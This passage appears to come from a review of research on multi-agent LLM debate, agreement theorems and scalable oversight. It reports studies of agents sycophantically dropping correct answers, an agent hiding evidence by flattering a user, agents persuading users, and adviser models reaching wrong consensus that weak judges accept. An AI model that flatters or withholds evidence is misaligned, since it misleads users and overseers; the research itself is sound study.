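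Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared votes before and after debate in ten groups of three agents, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B alone and in combination. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8 points. On MMLU, it fell in seven groups, most severely in a group of one Llama and two weaker Mistrals, which went from 40% to 28%. On GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, it rose in six groups. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, but the large ones are mostly losses. Agents were most likely to drop a right answer when no other agent shared it.

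Wynn and colleagues then told the agents to maximise their points, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. This didn't reduce switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases there were more of them. The instruction may have failed because the sycophancy was too strong for it to overcome, but it would also fail if the agents were already trying to be right and had either been persuaded by a bad argument or taken the others' answers as evidence.

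Taking them as evidence can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose an agent that is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions finds that two equally good, independent agents both disagree with it. The chance that it is right is now

$$\frac{0.6\times0.4^2}{0.6\times0.4^2+0.4\times0.6^2}=0.4.$$

The agent should switch to the other two agents' answer, even though it will give up a right answer in four out of ten such cases. A study therefore can't establish deference by counting switches from right to wrong unless it also counts switches from wrong to right. However, the agent makes a mistake if it treats copies of one model as independent. If the other two always make the same errors, they should count as one opinion, and the agent's own answer still has a 50% chance of being right.

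*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) includes controls that help separate these causes. Groups of ten copies of a small model worked on hard problems for three rounds. In one condition the agents read each other's reasoning, in another they only reconsidered their own answers, and in a third they read reasoning about unrelated problems. Accuracy on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with awkwardly large numbers, was as follows.

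| Model | Debate | Own answer only | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |

Debate came last with every model, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used two to three times as many tokens as reconsidering alone. The causes seem to vary by model. Ministral agents in a debate abandoned 70% of their right answers, but they didn't converge on the majority answer. Only 26.5% gave the previous round's most common answer, and they agreed with each other less than agents that had worked alone. Unrelated reasoning also hurt them, so extra text of any kind seems to have confused them.

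Qwen agents in a debate corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers and abandoned only 6.9% of their right ones, close to the 6.2% abandoned by agents that saw no one else's work. The debating agents still did worse as a group than agents that had no discussion. The worked example above suggests that this can happen because votes become less independent even as individual agents improve, which makes voting less useful.

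Bertalanič and Fortuna put more weight on modal sycophancy, the rate at which agents give the previous round's most common answer. It reached 95.4% in a preliminary test with Qwen2.5-32B, which they take as a sign that the problem grows with scale. But those agents abandoned none of their right answers. The measure counts an agent as sycophantic even if it gives the most common answer because that answer is right or because it held that answer all along. After the debate, though, at least one agent had the right answer on only 59.9% of problems, against 70.0% when the agents worked alone. Even if no agent gave in to another, early agreement seems to have stopped them from finding solutions they would otherwise have found.

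### Pressure without arguments

If the other agents give no arguments, persuasion can't explain why a model adopts their answer. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced such a test, BenchForm, modeled on Solomon Asch's 1950s conformity experiments with people. Six scripted agents answer a reasoning question before the model under test does. When all six gave the same wrong answer, GPT-4o missed 24% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, and Llama 3.1-405B missed 10%. These rates rose to 38% and 15% if the six had been right in earlier rounds.

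With some exceptions, the models didn't follow the group blindly. Qwen2-72B corrected 56% of its errors when the six were right and gave up 29% of its right answers when they were wrong. The much smaller Qwen2-7B was an exception, following the six 99% of the time when they were right and 95% when they were wrong.

Models can also err by rejecting a group's correct answer. In another version, the six agents gave wrong answers for several rounds and then a right one. Llama 3.1-405B gave wrong answers to 43% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, apparently because it had learned to distrust the group. Some distrust is sensible after such a record, but a remedy that only makes agents more sceptical would increase these errors.

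### When the agents know different things

Knowledge conflict can be fairly harmless when only one agent has bad information. In *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ju and colleagues (2025) planted false knowledge in one agent of a group and found little or no effect on the group's results, because the agents found other routes to a solution. Six unanimous agents, as in BenchForm, are much harder to deal with. Llama3-70B abandoned 70% of its right answers after a group with a bad record unanimously gave the right one, but 33% when only three of the six agreed.

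The case for debate is stronger when each agent holds different evidence. Suppose the travel agents must choose between two hotels. All three know two advantages of the Alfama. The Belém has three equally important advantages, but each agent knows a different one. Each agent therefore knows of two advantages for the Alfama and one for the Belém, so they vote unanimously for the Alfama. The Belém is better, three advantages to two, but they can find this out only by telling each other what they know. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and human groups often choose the worse option in such cases because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows.

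LLM groups have the same difficulty. In *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and five other models, and with every model the group did worse than a single agent that had all the information. Voting could not have solved these tasks either. The benchmarks on which voting beats debate give every agent the whole question, so the agents have no private facts to exchange. Real agents with separate tools often have such facts. For example, the flight agent has seen the fares and the hotel agent hasn't. The experiments suggest that agents in such a system should exchange what they have found before they exchange conclusions.

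### Remedies

Prompting agents to be more or less agreeable does little to improve accuracy. Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts, ranging from a peacemaker that seeks harmony to a troublemaker that readily disagrees, and tested every pairing. For two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA, the best pairing raised accuracy from 83.6% to 83.9%, while two peacemakers lowered it by more than 1.5 points. They recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers, but when a Qwen agent debated a Llama agent on the same benchmark, two troublemakers did best, and gained only about one point.

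Weng and colleagues got larger effects. They measured how often a model kept a right answer both when a trusted group was wrong and when a distrusted group was right. Telling Llama3-70B to think independently raised this rate from 29% to 40%, and asking it to double-check its answer raised the rate to 69%. But when a trusted group was wrong, asking Qwen2-72B to double-check made it give up 45% of its right answers instead of 31%. An operator would have to test such a prompt on the model in use.

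Models need training to report their confidence reliably. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's groups of agents, 79% to 96% of the confidence scores were the maximum, 100, and the scores had almost no relation to whether the answer was right, so other agents can learn little from seeing them. Zhu and colleagues' trained reports and the word probabilities that Yoa and colleagues used are better founded.

The simplest protection is to have agents commit to an answer before they read anyone else's, and to keep those first answers. Choi and colleagues tested a version in which agents that already agreed with the majority had to keep their answers. This raised the average score of a two-round debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% from voting on the first answers. When they had agents keep any correct answer, longer debates reached 83.6%. No real system can do this, because it would need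 to know the correct answers, but the result shows that agents often reach a correct answer and then change it during debate.

None of these experiments used a current frontier model, and it's unclear from the existing evidence how one would behave. In BenchForm, larger models kept their right answers more often, and the 32B Qwen model never gave one up. But the three more recent models in Wang and colleagues' exam debates often agreed on a wrong answer, even when they had disagreed at first. Better models would probably be harder to talk out of a correct answer, but if all the agents start with the same error, none of them has a reason to object to it.

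## Agreement between agents and humans

A group of agents can reason well together and still not do what its user wanted, as the travel agents did when they booked the €90 night flight. Voting or debating wouldn't have helped, because both only compare the agents' answers with each other.

Aligning each agent separately may not help either. Each agent in a group usually works on one part of the task, and *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent can come to put its role's objective above the overall goal. A budget agent told to save money is following its instructions when it prefers the night flight, so testing it against those instructions would not reveal a problem.

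### Losing track of what the user wants

Users also change their minds, and agents often keep acting on outdated requests. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned tasks that a program can grade into dialogues in which the user revises or withdraws some requirements. Over 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the dialogues contained more outdated information. Across eight models, fully correct solutions were significantly less common when a model had to work out the final task from such a dialogue than when it received the same task in a single message. Keeping an explicit list of current requirements raised the average score on another test from 0.367 to 0.467.

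*Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' drift from a goal levelled off, and that reminding them of the goal reduced it. The paper measured drift as how far the models' responses diverged from those of a reference that kept to the goal.

Both experiments tested models in conversation rather than groups of agents, and an instruction can get lost in more ways in a group. If the woman tells the flight agent that she now needs to arrive on Wednesday, the hotel agent finds out only if someone passes the message on. A shared list of current requirements would probably help. Rath's figures for groups over long periods come from a simulation, so it's hard to say how much worse the problem gets in them.

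### Aumann's agreement theorem

If the woman and her agents disagree, can they settle it by talking? In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners can't "agree to disagree". The theorem has three premises, which *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (2026) sets out:

- Common prior: before seeing any evidence, both gave every possible state of the world the same probability.
- Bayesian updating: both revise their probabilities by Bayes' theorem when they see evidence.
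- Common knowledge: each knows the other's current probability for the claim, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

Under these premises, both must give the claim the same probability. The proof is short. Let $C$ be the set of states that their common knowledge leaves open. The woman's evidence divides $C$ into parts, and in every part her probability for the claim $E$ is the same number $a$, since otherwise $a$ wouldn't be common knowledge. Her probability for $E$ over the whole of $C$ is therefore also $a$. The agent's evidence divides $C$ differently, but by the same argument its probability over the whole of $C$ is its own number $b$. They share a prior $P$, so

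$$a=P(E\mid C)=b.$$

Suppose the woman and an agent both start at 50% on whether a hotel has an airport shuttle. She remembers reading about one, which makes her 80% sure. The agent has found a listing that says there is no shuttle, and such listings are right 90% of the time, whichever way the truth lies. The agent reports its probability, 10%, and she reports hers. Each can work out the strength of the other's evidence from the number. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds in favour of a shuttle are now

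$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9}=\frac{4}{9},$$

and both arrive at 4/13, or about 31%.

Now suppose the agent is sycophantic and tells her that she's right. If she treats this as independent evidence that is 90% reliable, her odds become 4 × 9 = 36 to 1, and she is 97% sure. The two agree in both cases, but she is more confident after the exchange in which the agent hid the evidence from her. An agent that always agrees with her gives her no evidence, so she should have stayed at 80%.

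None of the premises holds strictly for a person and an LLM. The common prior is the least plausible, because the two have learned from very different experience. Bayesian updating may be a better approximation for some models than for others. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran et al., 2025) found that larger and more capable models came closer to Bayesian updating, but it tested models before the further training that turns them into assistants. Ordinary conversation can produce common knowledge. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that if the number of possible states is finite, two Bayesians who keep telling each other their current probabilities will agree after finitely many rounds. That requires both to report honestly, which the sycophantic agent didn't do.

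Two parties can reach the agreement the theorem describes without pooling their information. Suppose the woman and the agent each see one of two tossed coins, and the claim is that the coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although together they have enough information to settle the claim. The theorem also covers beliefs but not preferences, so two people who agree on every fact about a night flight can still differ on whether to take it. The theorem does apply to the factual question of whether the woman would accept the flight, but she holds most of the evidence on that, so the agents would have to ask her.

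### Agreement without perfect reasoners

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replace the common prior and Bayesian updating with a condition that people and programs might actually meet. For example, a doctor and a predictive model might assess a new patient every day. The model was trained on far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor can observe how this one reacts to touch. They take turns stating a probability until their estimates differ by at most $\epsilon$, and then both receive the true outcome.

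The condition, called conversation calibration, concerns their record over many days. On the days when the doctor said 60% and the model replied 70%, the event should have happened 70% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, and for the doctor's replies to the model. Bayesians with a correct prior meet this condition, but non-Bayesians can meet it too. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to make any predictive model meet it, whoever it talks to.

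If both parties are calibrated in this way, then over a long enough run they agree within

$$K=\frac{1}{\epsilon^2\delta}$$

rounds on all but a share $\delta$ of days. The reason is that disagreement improves accuracy. When a calibrated speaker departs from the previous number by more than $\epsilon$, the average squared error on those days falls by more than $\epsilon^2$. If the two were still disagreeing on a share $\delta$ of days after $K$ rounds, the average error would have fallen by more than $K\epsilon^2\delta$ in total. It can't fall by more than 1, so the disagreement has to end.

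The bound is 1,000 rounds for agreement to within 0.1 on 90% of days. That is too many to be practical for a doctor, but it is a worst case, and most conversations could be far shorter. If the two exchange only recommended actions, the bound drops to $1/(\epsilon\delta)$, or 100 rounds.

Two of the result's assumptions limit its use for LLM agents. The first is that the parties find out the truth after each conversation. This works for a diagnosis that a later test can check, but the woman will never learn whether she would have preferred the other hotel. The second is calibration, which doesn't make anyone share what they know. Suppose that claims the woman is 80% sure of are true 80% of the time. An agent that always repeats her number is then perfectly calibrated, and they agree immediately. Over many days, becoming calibrated would stop her from jumping to 97% when the agent agrees with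 her, but she would stay at 80% and never get to 31%.

What the parties tell each other matters too, as Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show with a small model. Let $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ be three facts, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice knows $b_1$ and $b_3$, Bob knows $b_2$, and the probability that they should act is

$$p=0.5+0.2\,b_1+0.15\,b_1b_2+0.1\,b_1b_2b_3.$$

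Suppose the facts are +1, −1 and +1, so $p$ is 0.45 and they shouldn't act. If they exchange probabilities, Alice starts with 0.7, because she can't use $b_3$ without knowing $b_2$. Bob infers $b_1$ from her number and says 0.55. Alice then infers $b_2$ and says 0.45, which is correct. If they exchange only recommendations, Alice says "act", and Bob agrees because 0.55 is above one half. He would have said "act" whatever $b_2$ was, so Alice learns nothing and they settle on acting. With these weights, they agree on the wrong action a quarter of the time. A human supervisor who can only click "approve" or "reject" has the same problem.

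Shi and colleagues also tested pairs of LLM agents that each saw half of a small maze and took turns advising on the next move. GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano did no better when they stated probabilities than when they just named a move, and GPT-4.1-mini did only slightly better. Correcting the probabilities with a small program trained on 100 other mazes at least doubled every model's success after four rounds. Some of this gain came from the fact that the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule that replaced any suggestion other than down or right with an even split between the two did about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5.

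The experiment involved no humans, but it suggests that an operator shouldn't pass an LLM's stated probabilities to a person without first checking them against outcomes. Sending more text didn't work either. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano agents solved almost no mazes when they received each other's full responses, although GPT-5.4-nano solved over 85% when it saw the whole maze.

### What agreement costs with many agents and objectives

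Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, also drops the assumption of a common prior and asks how much agents must communicate to agree. His model has $N$ agents, some of them human, and $M$ objectives, each of which scores every possible state between 0 and 1. The agents agree if, for every objective, any two of them expect scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability above $1-\delta$. He assumes unlimited computing power, perfect Bayesian updating and no dishonesty.

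Even then, there are cases in which every possible protocol has to exchange at least on the order of

$$M N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should settle on a short list of values for AI systems. The formula supports this only if the number of objectives is astronomical. With 100 objectives, four agents and a tolerance of 0.01, it comes to about 10,600 bits (leaving out a constant factor), which is less than a page of text.

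The number of possible states is a more serious obstacle. Nayebi's own protocol for ideal agents needs up to

$$O\!\left(MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\right)$$

messages, where $D$ is the number of states in the largest task. Fifty yes-or-no facts already make about $10^{15}$ states. He proves that a cost proportional to $D$ is unavoidable for one class of protocols, in which agents first construct a common prior in a particular way and no single message changes beliefs by much. Other protocols might avoid it.

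Nayebi calculates that two agents with limited computing power, one objective and very loose tolerances could need about $10^{10^{13}}$ steps to agree. This is an upper bound for one procedure, which also requires the agents to be hard to tell apart from perfect Bayesians, so it doesn't prove that agreement is impossible. His lower bound for limited agents is more informative. If the agents learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, and those beliefs differ only about a very rare state, they need an enormous number of samples to discover the difference. A user and her agents could likewise agree on a thousand ordinary trips and never find out that they disagree about what to do in an evacuation. This result supports Nayebi's advice to concentrate oversight on the cases where safety is at stake much better than the count of objectives does.

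### When to hand a decision to a human

Real systems can't wait for agreement on everything, so Hu and colleagues' moderator needs a rule for when to bring in a person. The conformal method that Wang and colleagues tested on exam questions provides such a rule. The person receives the question along with the answers the method couldn't rule out.

The method also sends people many questions they didn't need to see. It flagged 81.9% of the agents' wrong unanimous answers and 31.9% of the right ones. Of 4,020 unanimous answers, a human would have received about 1,575, including roughly 480 wrong ones. The error rate would have dropped from 14.6% among all unanimous answers to about 4% among those the system kept. At five minutes per question, the review would have taken 131 hours. The simple rule of acting when the averaged probability reaches 95% would have sent people about 190 fewer questions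 and let through about 15 more wrong answers.

The share of questions passed to people varies greatly by subject. In a version that acts as soon as a single answer is left, it would have been 93.8% for law and 1.8% for mathematics. The 95% guarantee doesn't cover this version, because it applies only when the round in which the system decides is fixed in advance.

Setting such a threshold also requires a set of past cases with known answers. An exam has an answer key, but the travel agents would need a long record of plans that this woman accepted or rejected, which a new user doesn't have.

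### Judging an argument by checking a few steps

Making each check shorter also saves a human reviewer's time. Suppose an agent reports that 130 of a hotel's 400 reviews complain about noise. To check this, the human has to read all 400. But if the agent also gives the running total after every review, a second agent that disputes the result can point to the first review where the total goes wrong, and the human reads only that one. Doubly-efficient debate is based on this idea. In the version that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes, one AI system sets out a computation step by step, a cross-examiner can stop it at any step, and the verifier rules on that step alone. Whichever system was right about that step wins the debate.

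Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that a constant amount of human judgement is enough to verify any computation whose length is polynomial in the size of its input. They assume that the AI systems can predict human judgements very accurately. They also name the fallibility of those judgements as an open problem, which is serious here because when a dispute comes down to one review, a human who misreads that review gives the victory to the wrong side.

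Often a person has to decide whether to believe a single model, with no opposing model to challenge it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate with a single adviser than with two debaters. The adviser in those experiments had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and many human judges erred because it obscured the relevant evidence. The paper proposes ignoring how convincing the adviser is and accepting an answer only if it passes a series of checks. If the checks are independent and a false claim has at most a one-in-four chance of passing each one, it passes five of them less than 0.1% of the time.

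Results are weaker for debates without checkable steps. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used small models (GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B) as judges, standing in for a human who knows less than the advisers. The advisers were pairs of stronger models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and exactly one adviser was right on each of the 620 hard questions. The judges got 19.6% right alone, 49.2% after a debate and 57.0% after reading the two advisers' separate arguments. They got 62.1% right when the advisers could change their answers and try to resolve their disagreement.

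The judge contributed almost nothing to collaboration's apparent success. When the advisers reached consensus, GPT-4o-mini, the judge, adopted it in 605 of 607 cases, including those in which the advisers had talked each other into the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps. Always believing the adviser that was right more often would have scored 64.6%, although a judge wouldn't know in advance which one that was. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than collaboration. A supervisor that approves whatever the advisers agree on adds no protection, and a tired human might behave much like GPT-4o-mini.

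### How agreeing agents influence people

Evidence is mixed on how readily people defer to a group of machines. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reviews attempts to repeat Asch's conformity experiments with robots in place of human actors. One found no significant conformity, another found that people conformed, and in a third, children went along with the robots while adults tended to resist. Merely watching two robots reach consensus affected people's confidence in opinions they had already stated.

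*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that people in groups that included AI agents were less willing to adopt an expression from a partner they took to be an AI, but more willing to adopt one that was close to the group's norm. Labelling agents as AI may therefore offer some protection from their influence, but less once they have shifted the norm.

Agreement among agents that aren't independent is weak evidence for people too. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) points out that anyone can set up many agents that draw on the same data, so the number of agents doesn't indicate how accurate they are. If three sycophantic agents tell the woman that there is a shuttle, and she treats each as independent and 90% reliable, her confidence rises from 80% to 99.97%.

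Agents could also reach agreement with a person by persuading her to change her mind. This matters for any definition of agreement that doesn't specify whose view should change. Nayebi's criterion treats humans and AI agents alike, so agents could satisfy it by persuading the woman to accept the night flight. Collina and colleagues' protocol is safer in this respect because it tests both parties against what happened, but it can't do that for a matter of preference.

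The precautions suggested for debating agents are easy for people to take too. The woman can write down her requirements and her own estimate before she sees what the agents recommend, and ask each agent what it found and where, instead of what it concluded. An agent that had merely agreed with her about the shuttle would then have to either give her the listing, which shows there is no shuttle, or lie about what it found.
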